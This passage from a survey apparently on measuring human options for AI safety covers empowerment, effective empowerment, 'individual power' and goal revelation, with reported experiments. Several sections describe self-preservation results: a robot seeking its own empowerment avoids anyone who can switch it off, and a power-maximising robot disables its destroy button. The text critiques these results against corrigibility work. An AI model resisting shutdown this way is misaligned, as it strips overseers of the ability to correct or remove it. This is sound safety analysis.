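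Measuring the person's empowerment corrects some mistakes of attainable utility preservation. A woman's empowerment drops sharply when a robot locks her in a room and rises when the robot gives her the only key.

The robot's own empowerment, which stands in for self-preservation, is more worrying. In another simulation, a safety mechanism turned the robot off whenever it came too close to the person, so the robot's empowerment was zero there. A robot that tries to increase its own empowerment therefore has a reason to stay away from anyone who can switch it off. The quantity for obedience counteracts this because it is highest where the person can affect the robot, but the robot's behavior then depends on how a designer weights the two quantities. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot might need only the person's empowerment over a long enough period, because a broken or unresponsive robot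 can't help anyone later.

### Assistance without knowing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an assistant could help people by raising their empowerment instead of guessing what they wanted. The assistant's reward was R + c · E, where R covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E is the person's estimated empowerment, and c sets the weight of E.

Du and colleagues tested an assistant in a gridworld where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but was not told which square the person was trying to reach. The researchers ran 100 trials of each set-up. They estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. The table gives the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

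| What the assistant did | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.4 steps) | 100% (2.6 steps) |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5 steps) | 55% (3.3 steps) |
| Inferred the goal from every possible square | 90% (4.4 steps) | 50% (2.3 steps) |
| Raised empowerment | 100% (5.2 steps) | 100% (4.8 steps) |

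Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and neither made progress. The empowerment assistant never failed this way, although it took longer. Goal inference was better when the list of candidate goals was short and correct, so the advantage of ignoring goals depends on how badly an assistant would otherwise misjudge them.

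Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game where the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A learned copilot could override the player's controls but had no information about where the flags were. After 25 practice rounds, each person played 50 rounds with a copilot that received an empowerment bonus and 50 with one that didn't, in varying order. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it.

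The players also agreed more strongly that the first copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with this copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Players' comments suggested that the copilot gave them stability but somewhat reduced their control of the side thrusters. When c was set too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air can reach many more places than one on the ground.

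The bonus in this study was the variance of the endpoints of ten random flights simulated from each position, not channel capacity. If a person can reach only the two ends of a road ten miles long, the variance of their position is 25 and their empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach all eleven milestones, the variance falls to 10 but their empowerment rises to 3.46 bits. Like Klemisch-Ahlert's measure of range, variance gives little weight to the options in between. It also rises if gusts of wind scatter the lander, even though gusts reduce the pilot's control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes that noise is low and the same everywhere.

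*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach that Tim Franzmeyer and two co-authors published in 2022. Their assistant increases the number of choices open to another agent, which it calculates from the states that agent can reach, without looking at the agent's actions. This takes less computation, but the reachable states alone don't show whether the agent controls which one it ends up in. Suppose one of the planner's boats takes a man to one of ten towns at random. He can reach ten states, but his empowerment is zero because nothing he does affects which town he ends up in.

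### Capacity and effective empowerment

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) builds on effective empowerment, a version of the measure that Vivek Myers and several co-authors proposed in 2024 for assisting people without inferring their rewards. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, based on how the person actually behaves, without searching for the mix of actions that would maximize it. The 2024 assistant learned it by contrastive training, in which a neural network learns to tell real pairs of actions and later states from mismatched ones. This works in larger environments than exact calculation does, though Ellis and colleagues note that the earlier tests were still in simple gridworlds and video games.

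Effective empowerment can be much lower than capacity but never higher, because capacity is the maximum over all mixes of actions, including the one the agent actually uses. Suppose two roads lead from a man's house, and he takes one of them 90% of the time. His capacity is 1 bit, but his effective empowerment is only 0.47 bits. If he always takes the same road, his effective empowerment is zero, and closing the other road doesn't lower it.

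An AI that preserves only effective empowerment can take away any option a person doesn't currently use. Sen's fasting person and starving person score the same on this measure if the fasting person never breaks the fast. Adaptive preferences cause a similar problem. A woman who has given up hope of going to university already behaves as though it were closed to her, so closing it to her wouldn't lower her effective empowerment. Capacity would reflect the loss in both cases, but an AI can't learn capacity just by watching what people do, because it has to know what would happen if they behaved differently.

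### Language model assistants

Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often start helpfully but then suggest too much, and the programmer accepts a long block of code and has to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write whatever was obvious and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

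Their method, called Empower, turns this into a rule for choosing training examples:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable each continuation of the text is, given only what comes before the cut.
3. Find the longest stretch of the real continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest exactly that stretch.

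Suppose the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of about 0.90, and all four together about 0.45. With a threshold of 0.80, the assistant learns to suggest the first three and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Entropy limits empowerment because the mutual information between the next token and the future text can't be greater than the next token's entropy. If a language model can easily predict the token, the token's entropy is low. Typing it would then give the programmer little influence over the future text, so the programmer gives up little by leaving it to the assistant.

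The converse doesn't hold, because the name of a variable may be very hard to predict without making any difference to the program. Ellis and colleagues use a single sample of text to estimate an upper bound on effective empowerment, which is itself at most the capacity. They don't check how many programs the person could write afterwards. Their method is better described as a way of leaving unpredictable decisions to the person than as a measurement of the person's options.

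The "human" text in the training data came from a language model, Gemma-3-27B, which had attempted 4,138 competitive programming problems. In simulated tests, the same model played the programmer on 554 new problems, taking turns with the assistant for up to 50 rounds. The comparison assistants included untrained models and models trained to suggest a fixed or random number of tokens. On average, Empower raised the simulated programmer's success rate by 192% over one of the trained alternatives. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, Empower's success rate was more than double that of the strongest alternative.

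Ellis and colleagues also used a score that falls as the programmer reads and writes more. A wrong program scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.999 to the power of 0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written. For example, a programmer who reads 1,000 suggested tokens and writes 200 to get a correct program scores 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. Empower also did best on this score, so its advantage didn't come from making the programmer read more. Results were similar with a second model in the programmer's role.

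They then tested the method on 18 people. Each person worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant was the Empower version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the other was the untrained model with suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

| Result | Empower | Untrained model |
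|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 14 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The preference for Empower (p = 0.015, one-sided) and the differences in acceptance and deletion are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in relevance could easily be. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. Because Empower interrupted them less, they accepted fewer of its suggestions, roughly 17 per participant compared with 21 for the other assistant.

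This is good evidence that people like an assistant that says less and stops earlier, but weaker evidence that empowerment is the reason. Participants never tried the assistants trained to give fixed-length suggestions, so the study can't separate the effect of choosing where to stop from the effect of shorter suggestions or of training in general. The threshold was also much looser, allowing suggestions with a total probability as low as 0.0625, compared with about 0.80 in the simulations. The researchers chose it because people in a pilot study liked it. The study reports what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved more problems or could do more afterwards.

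Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to extend to assistants that act in the world, which could automatically take any action the person would predictably have taken. But predictability is a poor guide to what people want to hand over. Automating predictable actions seems harmless in programming, since few people enjoy typing standard code. For a herder who takes his animals to pasture every morning, though, the walk may be the point of keeping them and the part of the day he values most, even if an assistant could save him hours by doing it.

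Other work measures the empowerment of language models themselves. According to Ellis and colleagues, Song and two co-authors found in 2025 that a model's effective empowerment on web tasks correlates closely with its success at them. Such measurements could help people notice when an AI system is gaining influence. Ellis and colleagues warn that training an assistant to increase its own empowerment would produce a system that seeks power in general.

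### Horizons and sensors

A designer using empowerment doesn't have to list goals but still has to choose a time horizon. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent in a cell with walls one step away can have the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. If the horizon is too short for the woman in the room to reach the door, locking it doesn't lower her empowerment. A very long horizon hides other losses. In the maze of 100 squares, an agent with 100 steps can reach every square from any other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. Locking the woman in for an afternoon would barely change her ten-year empowerment, because ten years from now she could still be almost anywhere.

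Salge and Polani accept this limit. They mention environmental laws, which restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later. A robot with a short horizon would treat such laws as a pure loss. They consider the measure best suited to keeping robots from getting in people's way in the short term, and most of the decisions facing the planner in the valley fall outside that use.

The designer must also choose which results count as different, by specifying the agent's sensors. Salge and colleagues describe a gridworld where an agent can push a box. The agent's empowerment is higher near the box if its sensors register the box, because it can bring about more distinguishable results there. Otherwise, the box doesn't affect its empowerment. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor is a matrix that picks out the parts of the future state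 an agent seeks to control. The paper also adds noise to the sensor, since an agent that could distinguish infinitely many positions would otherwise have infinite empowerment.

When the measure is applied to a person, this choice determines what the AI protects. If the model of the woman's senses includes only her location, locking a door counts as a serious loss, but changing her bank password doesn't count at all. If the model includes everything, trivial details dominate the measure. In the example of the gravel heap and the clinic road, permanently closing the road halves the 2,000 reachable states, a loss of 1 bit, while setting the gravel in concrete leaves only two states, a loss of about 10 bits. Empowerment therefore gives the gravel ten times the weight of the road, whereas relative reachability gave it only twice the weight.

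Salge and Polani present the choice of sensors as useful, because a designer can limit the sensors to those tied to abilities worth preserving, and the same formula will then protect those abilities in any robot and any situation. This is a fair answer to the gravel problem, but it means giving up the claim that the measure needs no judgement about what matters, because the designer is again drawing up a list like Nussbaum's.

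### Bits that nobody wants

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) criticise empowerment for leaving out goals. People care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies, so most of the results an action could produce matter to no one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximises capacity can prefer giving someone a board of useless switches to letting them reach every goal they might have.

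Capacity is also calculated as if people know what their actions do. The lift that always goes the wrong way has a capacity of one bit, the same as a working lift, but a visitor who doesn't know about the fault ends up on the wrong floor every time. An AI could rearrange the controls of everything in a town without lowering anyone's empowerment, even though everyone would have to learn them again.

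Other people's choices also count as noise when empowerment is measured. Salge and Polani report that an agent seeking its own empowerment avoids others it can't predict, because their choices make the results of its own actions less certain. For the same reason, an assistant trying to raise a woman's empowerment would have some incentive to keep her unpredictable friends away. In a computer game, researchers reduced a similar problem by having a companion character assume that the player would never do anything to destroy it. But even well-meaning friends are unpredictable, and most people wouldn't want a friend who did only what they expected.

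Another objection is that people don't choose actions according to the mix that defines capacity. With four roads to four places, that mix picks a road at random, whereas someone with a destination takes the road that leads there. Salge and Polani reply that the mix is used only to score each situation. An agent may prefer a position from which it could jump off a cliff, even if it never jumps. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues agree that the mix is not a prediction of behaviour, but they question the score itself. Someone with four possible goals needs at most 2 bits to pursue whichever one they have, so an assistant that raises their capacity from 2 bits to 20 may be adding nothing they can use.

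To see how much this matters in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 situations each. In each situation, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, all of which the person might want. They ranked the situations once by capacity and once by a score based on the person's chances of reaching each goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings in every environment. Capacity is therefore only a rough guide to whether people can get what they want, even under conditions that favour it.

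Defenders of empowerment don't claim that it is enough by itself. Salge and Polani treat it as secondary to the robot's main job and say that their three quantities aren't a complete account of ethical behaviour. Du and colleagues want to combine it with goal inference. These are reasons to use empowerment as a limit on an AI with some other task, but all the experiments described above rewarded assistants for increasing it. Yang and colleagues come closer to such a limit by measuring how much an assistant lowers a bystander's effective empowerment compared with a reference assistant.

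The most useful result for a constraint also comes from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who prove that capacity limits how many separate goals a person can be sure of reaching. If a person can be sure of reaching whichever of N separate goals they choose, their capacity over the same period must be at least log₂ N bits. Someone who could enter any of sixteen occupations therefore has a capacity of at least 4 bits. If an AI's project would reduce her capacity to 1 bit, she could no longer be sure of entering whichever occupation she chooses, and the AI can work this out without knowing which one she wants. However, she may still lose the occupation she wanted even if the project leaves her with 4 bits or more.

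## Measuring power by the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham consider every goal a person might have and ask how likely she would be to reach it if she tried. They combine these probabilities into a single number, measured in bits, which they call individual power. Unlike empowerment, which counts any result a person can control, even one nobody cares about, individual power counts only possible goals, and only to the extent that she would actually reach them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* introduced the idea, and the 2026 paper derives most of the formula from general conditions.

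### How attainable one goal is

A goal here is a set of states. The goal of being a qualified nurse, for example, contains every state of the world in which the person is a qualified nurse, whatever else is true. The attainability C(s) of a goal from state s follows three rules:

- If s already belongs to the goal, C(s) = 1.
- If the process has ended without reaching the goal, C(s) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(s) = γ · E[C(s′)], where s′ is the next state, E takes the average over possible next states, and γ is the person's discount factor.

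Suppose a young woman in the valley might want to become a nurse. In a year she has an 80% chance of getting a college place and, if she gets one, a 90% chance of qualifying a year later. Failing at either step ends the attempt. With γ = 0.95, the goal's attainability once she has a place is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Today it is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.855, or about 0.65.

The average depends on what she would do if she had this goal, what the AI will do, and what other people do, averaged over the goals they might have. The AI doesn't need to know whether she wants to be a nurse.

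Heitzig and Potham derive part of this recursion from conditions on attainability. Among other things, they require it to depend only on the probability of each possible future, and to be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. Until the person reaches the goal, it must depend only on its possible next values. Many formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest, calling the choice pragmatic. Because attainability always lies between 0 and 1, nobody gets extra weight for wanting something intensely.

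### From many goals to one number

Individual power combines the attainabilities of all the person's possible goals:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ

The sum has one term for each goal, and the exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much more weight the measure gives to goals a person can reach reliably than to doubtful ones. Heitzig and Potham prove that seven conditions imply this formula when power is measured in bits.

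| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Only the attainabilities matter, not which goals they belong to |
| Monotonicity | Making any goal more attainable increases power, without sudden jumps |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect how they compare |
| Unreachable goals | Adding a goal that the person can't reach changes nothing |
| Reliability | Moving attainability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power |
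| Delay | Multiplying every attainability by the same factor never changes how two situations compare |
| Composition | If two areas of life don't affect each other, and each goal combines one aim from each, the powers add up |

Neutrality, monotonicity, independence and the condition on unreachable goals imply that power depends on a sum with one term per goal, where unreachable goals add zero. Reliability requires each term to grow faster and faster as the goal's attainability, C, rises. The delay condition then leaves only terms of the form C^ζ with ζ above 1. If everything takes a year longer, each C is multiplied by 0.95, so the whole sum is multiplied by 0.95^ζ and the ranking stays the same. Composition requires taking the logarithm of the sum. Someone who can choose among four jobs and, separately, between two houses has eight combinations, and the logarithm turns 4 × 2 into 2 + 1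 bits.

Neutrality and independence have much the same effect here as the axioms of Pattanaik and Xu. When every goal is either certain or impossible, individual power is again the logarithm of the number of options. A choice between a red car and a blue car counts for as much as a choice between a car and a train, and becoming a hitman counts for as much as becoming a nurse.

The measure differs from a count of reachable goals when success is uncertain. The table uses ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham recommend, and ignores delays.

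| Situation | Sum of C² | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can bring about any of four goals for certain | 4 × 1² = 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| She can choose between two coins, each of which decides between two of the four goals | 4 × (½)² = 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| One of the four goals comes about whatever she does | 1² = 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chance picks one of the four goals whatever she does | 4 × (¼)² = ¼ | −2 bits | 0 bits |

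Part of their case for ζ = 2 is the symmetry between the top and bottom rows, where complete control by the person gives 2 bits and complete control by chance gives −2. (The 2026 paper also requires the present state to satisfy some possible goal, which keeps power from falling below zero. These examples leave that goal out, as some of the paper's own do.)

This symmetry is a weak reason for a choice with large consequences. At ζ = 2, a woman with a 50% chance of getting whichever of four careers she wants has no more power than a woman whose career someone else has fixed for life, though few people would think them equally free.

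The reliability condition causes more trouble when the measure is used as a constraint. Suppose a woman could become a herder with probability 0.9 and a nurse with probability 0.3. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.9² + 0.3² = 0.90. If an AI makes herding certain and nursing impossible, the sum rises to 1, so the AI has increased her power by this measure. With ζ = 1.1, the same act lowers the sum from about 1.16 to 1 and counts as a loss. So ζ determines how far the constraint protects people's unlikely ambitions, which are often the ones that matter most to them.

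### What the measure adds and what it needs

Individual power also takes account of human error. Channel capacity assumes the best possible use of every action, but attainability depends on a model of how people behave. In the model that Heitzig and Potham sketch, a person acts partly from habit and otherwise chooses better actions more often than worse ones. If one of two buttons gives her what she wants, and her degree of rationality β is 2, she presses the right one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. Her power over the two results is then about 0.63 bits instead of 1.

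The model can also include false beliefs. For the visitor who doesn't know that the lift always goes the wrong way, the attainability of both floors is zero.

Expectations about other people matter for the same reason. Drivers who expect everyone to keep to the right will do so themselves, so a robot that drives on the left will cause collisions that reduce what those drivers can do afterwards. In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham therefore hypothesize, but do not prove, that a robot that increases human power will follow such social norms.

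This measure depends on the AI's model of human behaviour, and squaring the probabilities magnifies the model's mistakes. If an AI estimates that a herder has only a 10% chance of succeeding in business, that goal adds 0.01 to the sum, a hundredth of what a goal the herder is sure to reach would add. The AI could then remove the option of going into business while barely reducing the herder's measured power, even if the herder would have done well.

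The measure also needs a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw it from language models' general knowledge of human goals, which would avoid collecting data about individuals. They acknowledge that the list can distort the measure if some goals come in many more variations than others. To avoid this, they suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that no separate list is needed. But then, ignoring delays, the gravel heap again outweighs the clinic road by as much as it does with empowerment.

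To calculate any of this, the AI also needs a model of the world. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) points out that this model must already contain the relevant people, options and consequences, so its quality is a matter of safety. If the model leaves out the herders, the calculation will not include the power they lose when their pasture is flooded. Heitzig and Potham worry in particular about "wishful thinking", where training produces a convenient but inaccurate model or set of goals. They call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

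The only experiment so far, in the 2025 paper, is small. A robot shared a gridworld with a simulated person who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted to reach, so every open square counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way, which shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from the measure alone. The experiment doesn't show that individual power is better than empowerment, because opening the door would also have raised the number of squares the person could reach.

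### Confirmations and commitments

Most of what researchers know about individual power comes from mathematical examples in which increasing it is a robot's objective, not a constraint. These examples still show what the measure rewards.

In one example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time when asked which. The robot decides in advance how many matching answers it needs before it acts. If the answers don't match, the robot and the person start again. Each answer takes one step, and γ = 0.99.

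| Answers required | Chance that a round ends in the wrong action | Attainability of what the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.958 |

The robot therefore asks for one confirmation. A second would prevent a few more mistakes, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit. The 2025 paper calculated two confirmations for the same case because its formula left out the time taken by the final, successful round. A robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because channel capacity does not account for mistakes.

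This calculation assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's power at that moment. If it also counts her later power, the robot has a reason to ask more often, because she keeps her choice until the robot acts on it. Heitzig and Potham argue that the robot must eventually obey, because otherwise she could never have reached the goal. But its frequent questions could still make it tiresome to give orders to.

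The measure also increases when a robot makes commitments to a person. Suppose a robot can perform task A or task B and has two unlabelled buttons. If it performs A regardless, the person can reach one goal for certain, which gives her 0 bits. If it secretly assigns a different task to each button, she can only guess which to press, so each goal has an attainability of ½ and she has −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a careful person can get either task done, which gives her 1 bit.

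The 2025 paper got this result by modelling people as if they expected the worst action that the robot hadn't ruled out. This assumption was meant to encourage commitments, not to describe how people think. The 2026 paper replaces it with a more general theorem. If a person is fully rational, and so considers every action that the robot hasn't ruled out to be possible, a robot that maximises her power does at least as well by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway. A real robot couldn't explain a complicated plan in full, so it would have to choose which commitments to communicate. If it had only a few buttons, it would try to label them with the plans that together served the widest range of goals.

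### Pausing and destroying the robot

The most troubling result concerns a robot that has a pause button and a destroy button and can disable either one. A person has power y while the robot is helping her and a smaller power x when it isn't. Pausing or destroying the robot could itself be one of her goals, so each working button adds to her power. The robot assumes that at each step she will pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q. She can undo a pause, but if she destroys the robot, her power stays at x forever.

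Heitzig and Potham find that, for most values of these quantities, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the difference between y and x is too large. In their example, with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount factor of 0.99, it leaves the pause button working if p is below about 1/11 and q isn't negligible. By the same formulas, if p is 5%, it leaves the destroy button working only when q is below about 0.1%.

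The proof appears to mix two units. The 2026 paper measures power in bits, but its formulas for this example make sense only if 100 and 90 are numbers of attainable goals, the unit that the 2025 paper used. On that reading, the robot adds only about a tenth to the number of goals the person could attain alone. If power is measured in bits throughout, with the paper's settings for inequality aversion at 1, the robot permits pausing only if 0.99 · p · (2^(y−x) − 1) is below 1. The robot is therefore less willing to let anyone pause it when it believes it is more useful. If it multiplies the person's attainable goals by 16, a difference of 4 bits, it permits pausing only when p is below about 7%. If it multiplies them by a thousand, p must be below about 0.1%.

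Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lists the standard requirements, which include shutting down when asked and having no incentive to prevent shutdown. A robot that disables its own destroy button fails the second requirement.

The robot's refusal has some justification, since losing a very useful assistant for ever does reduce what people can do. Heitzig and Potham note that the robot refuses only when refusing increases human power as they measure it, and they leave open whether this is undesirable. Few people would want the planner's self-driving boats to stop halfway across the lake because a passenger accidentally pressed a switch, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also argues that the right shutdown behaviour can depend on the circumstances.

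But here the robot judges the circumstances, using its own model of the world and its own list of goals. People want a destroy button mainly in case that model or list is wrong. A robot that overestimates its own usefulness will overestimate y, so it is most likely to disable the button when people most need it.

The calculation also treats a press of the button as an accident with probability q, from which the robot learns nothing. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, reached a more reassuring result. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises it, an AI will accept shutdown if it is trying to serve a person's goals but is unsure what they are. For such an AI, the person's decision to switch it off is evidence that it was about to do something she didn't want. Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, so it can't draw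 that conclusion. They suggest a compromise in which the robot starts out ignorant of people's goals and gradually learns them, but they haven't worked out what such a robot would do with the buttons.

They also suggest having the robot assume a small chance that it will break down, or become corrupt and start working against human power. The main aim is to stop people from depending on the robot too much. This assumption would also give the destroy button some value as protection, though again nobody has redone the calculation.

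In its current form, a robot that maximises this measure would defeat much of the measure's purpose, because people would lose the power to get rid of the robot. Turning the measure into a constraint doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one version that Heitzig and Potham propose, an action is permissible only if long-term power is expected to be at least as high afterwards as if today's level lasted for ever. Suppose both buttons work today. If the robot disables one, the person loses an option. If it leaves them alone, she may press one and lose the robot's help. Neither course meets the condition, which is a simple example of Heitzig and Potham's warning that it can be impossible to meet. It would be safer to leave the buttons out of the calculation and forbid the robot to touch them, whatever it predicts about anyone's power.

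### Influence without attainment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is how much an observer could learn, in bits, about which goal a person is pursuing by watching what happens. For goals that exclude one another and are equally likely, they prove a chain of bounds:

floor set by attainability ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actual behaviour ≤ channel capacity

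Suppose a person has two possible goals and reaches the one she is pursuing 90% of the time. An observer who guesses her goal from what she achieves will be wrong at most 10% of the time. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, what she achieves must then carry at least 0.531 bits of information about her goal. This minimum rises with individual power. Her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so the results can't carry more information about it than her actions do. The information in her actions, like effective empowerment, can't exceed the capacity.

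None of these steps works in reverse. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this for capacity with an example. A person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. A robot can either unlock the rooms or give her a board of seven switches unrelated to the rooms. Capacity here counts every distinguishable history, not just the final state.

| What the robot does | Distinguishable histories | Capacity | Rooms she can enter |
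|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the switches work and keeps the rooms locked | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 9 bits | None |
| Unlocks the rooms and freezes the switches | 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 | 3.70 bits | All four |

With the switches, at each step she can flip one of the seven or wait. With the rooms, she can enter any of the four at any of the three steps, or never enter one. A robot that maximises capacity chooses the switches by a margin of 5.3 bits, and more switches or more steps would widen the margin without limit. A robot that maximises individual power chooses the rooms, because four goals she can reach with certainty are worth 2 bits and the switches make no goal attainable.

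A rule that only forbade an AI to lower anyone's empowerment would also fail here. If the rooms were open at first, the AI could lock them and hand over the switches, and measured empowerment would rise. Similarly, the planner in the valley could end every livelihood and still satisfy the rule by giving each household a panel that controls the coloured lights along the top of the dam.

Revelation can also be high without attainment. Suppose an interface has two settings and gives a person the result she wants 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it fails in the same way whatever she wanted. Someone then swaps the two results, but she keeps using the interface as before.

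| Interface | Goal revelation | Attainability of each goal |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 0.9 |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0 |

An observer who knows about the swap can tell what she wanted just as well as before, even though she never gets it. A measure that ignores which result goes with which goal therefore gives both interfaces the same score. In practice she would probably notice the swap and adapt, and could then reach both goals again. But adapting takes time, and it may not be possible if she uses the interface only once, for example to apply for a college place.

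Since Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built both examples to make the measures disagree, they also compared the measures in the 1,000 random environments described in the previous section, which contain 50,000 situations in all. The chain of bounds held in every situation. On average, capacity was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the attainability floor 0.274. Individual power averaged 1.23 bits. It can exceed capacity because the chain limits only the floor calculated from it.

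Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then checked how often two measures picked the same situation as the best of the 50 in its environment. Capacity and revelation agreed in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the attainability floor in 41.8%. Two random picks from 50 would agree only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. Near misses were also common. The situation with the highest floor ranked, on average, above about 96% of the others for revelation. So in ordinary environments, a designer who used the wrong measure would usually make a fairly small mistake.

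However, agreement was more likely in these environments because they contained nothing like the useless switches or the swapped results. Agreement also fell as the number of goals and actions grew, and the real world has far more of both. An AI that searches hard for ways to raise capacity is more likely than a random generator to find something like the switches.

Influence doesn't guarantee attainment, and even a rising capacity doesn't show that people can still reach their goals. An option constraint therefore has to refer to attainability, which requires a list of goals, with all the difficulties that brings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't consider any of the three measures a safe objective by itself, and they warn that a robot told to maximise attainability could exploit the choice of goals.

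Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also offer a way to measure people's power after an AI is in use. It needs records of which goals people pursued, how often they reached them, and how often they would have reached them by chance. If there are four goals and people succeed 90% of the time, when chance alone would give 25%, goal revelation is at least 1.37 bits. The success rate matters more, because people who reliably fail also reveal something about their goals. They advise against training an AI on this measurement, since rewarding a system for its score corrupts the score. An auditor could still use the records to check whether people who set out to become traders or boat mechanics succeed as often as the planner's model predicted. But the records would leave out anyone who gave up on a goal before trying.

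## Options that people cannot use, do not want or are steered towards

Most methods of ranking option sets assume that adding an option never makes a set worse. The usual reason, given in class notes from Pomona College, is that nobody has to take an extra option, so people who don't want it lose nothing and people who do want it gain. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982) that the assumption is false. An AI that relies on it could burden people with options they don't want, or refuse to help them get rid of such options.

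### What an extra option can cost

Dworkin pointed out that choosing takes time and effort, and that others can hold people responsible for their choices. In one of his cases, parents receive a test result and have to decide whether to have a child. A Pomona College class that discussed the case added that the parents would face social pressure both to have the child and not to. If people see the child as the parents' choice, they may also feel less obliged to help the parents.

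The philosopher David Velleman argued that a new option can destroy an old one. The blog post *Making Suicide an Option* (2009) summarises his example of a dinner invitation. Before a woman is invited, she can stay at home by default. Afterwards she can stay at home only by refusing her host, which she may like less than either going to the dinner or never having been invited. Velleman also mentions a cashier who is safer if he cannot open the shop's safe, because a robber then gains nothing by threatening him.

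A defender of the assumption can reply that the invitation replaces the woman's option of "staying in" with "staying in by refusing", rather than simply adding an option. This saves the assumption but makes it much harder for an AI to apply. The woman spends the same evening at home whether or not she was invited, so an AI would have to understand manners to notice that she had lost anything.

Velleman was arguing against a legal right to die, which he thought would turn staying alive from a default into a choice that patients might have to justify. *Against the Right to Die* assumes for the sake of argument that patients never choose wrongly, so the harm he describes can't come from mistakes. It also distinguishes valuing a patient's autonomy as a goal, which means maximising the patient's options, from valuing it as a constraint, which means reaching only those decisions in which the patient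 could be imagined taking part. An AI that adopted the goal would hand out invitations freely, while one that respected the constraint would consider whether the woman would want to receive one.

### Giving up options on purpose

The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who deliberately limit their own choices. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls his early idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a herder would sell a field for anything above £16,000, and a buyer would pay up to £20,000. The herder signs a contract to pay his neighbour £5,000 if he ever sells for less than £19,000. Any lower offer would now leave him with under £14,000, so he will refuse it, and a buyer who knows this does best to pay £19,000. An AI that considered only the herder's options would have tried to talk him out of signing, even though he gets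 more money by having fewer options.

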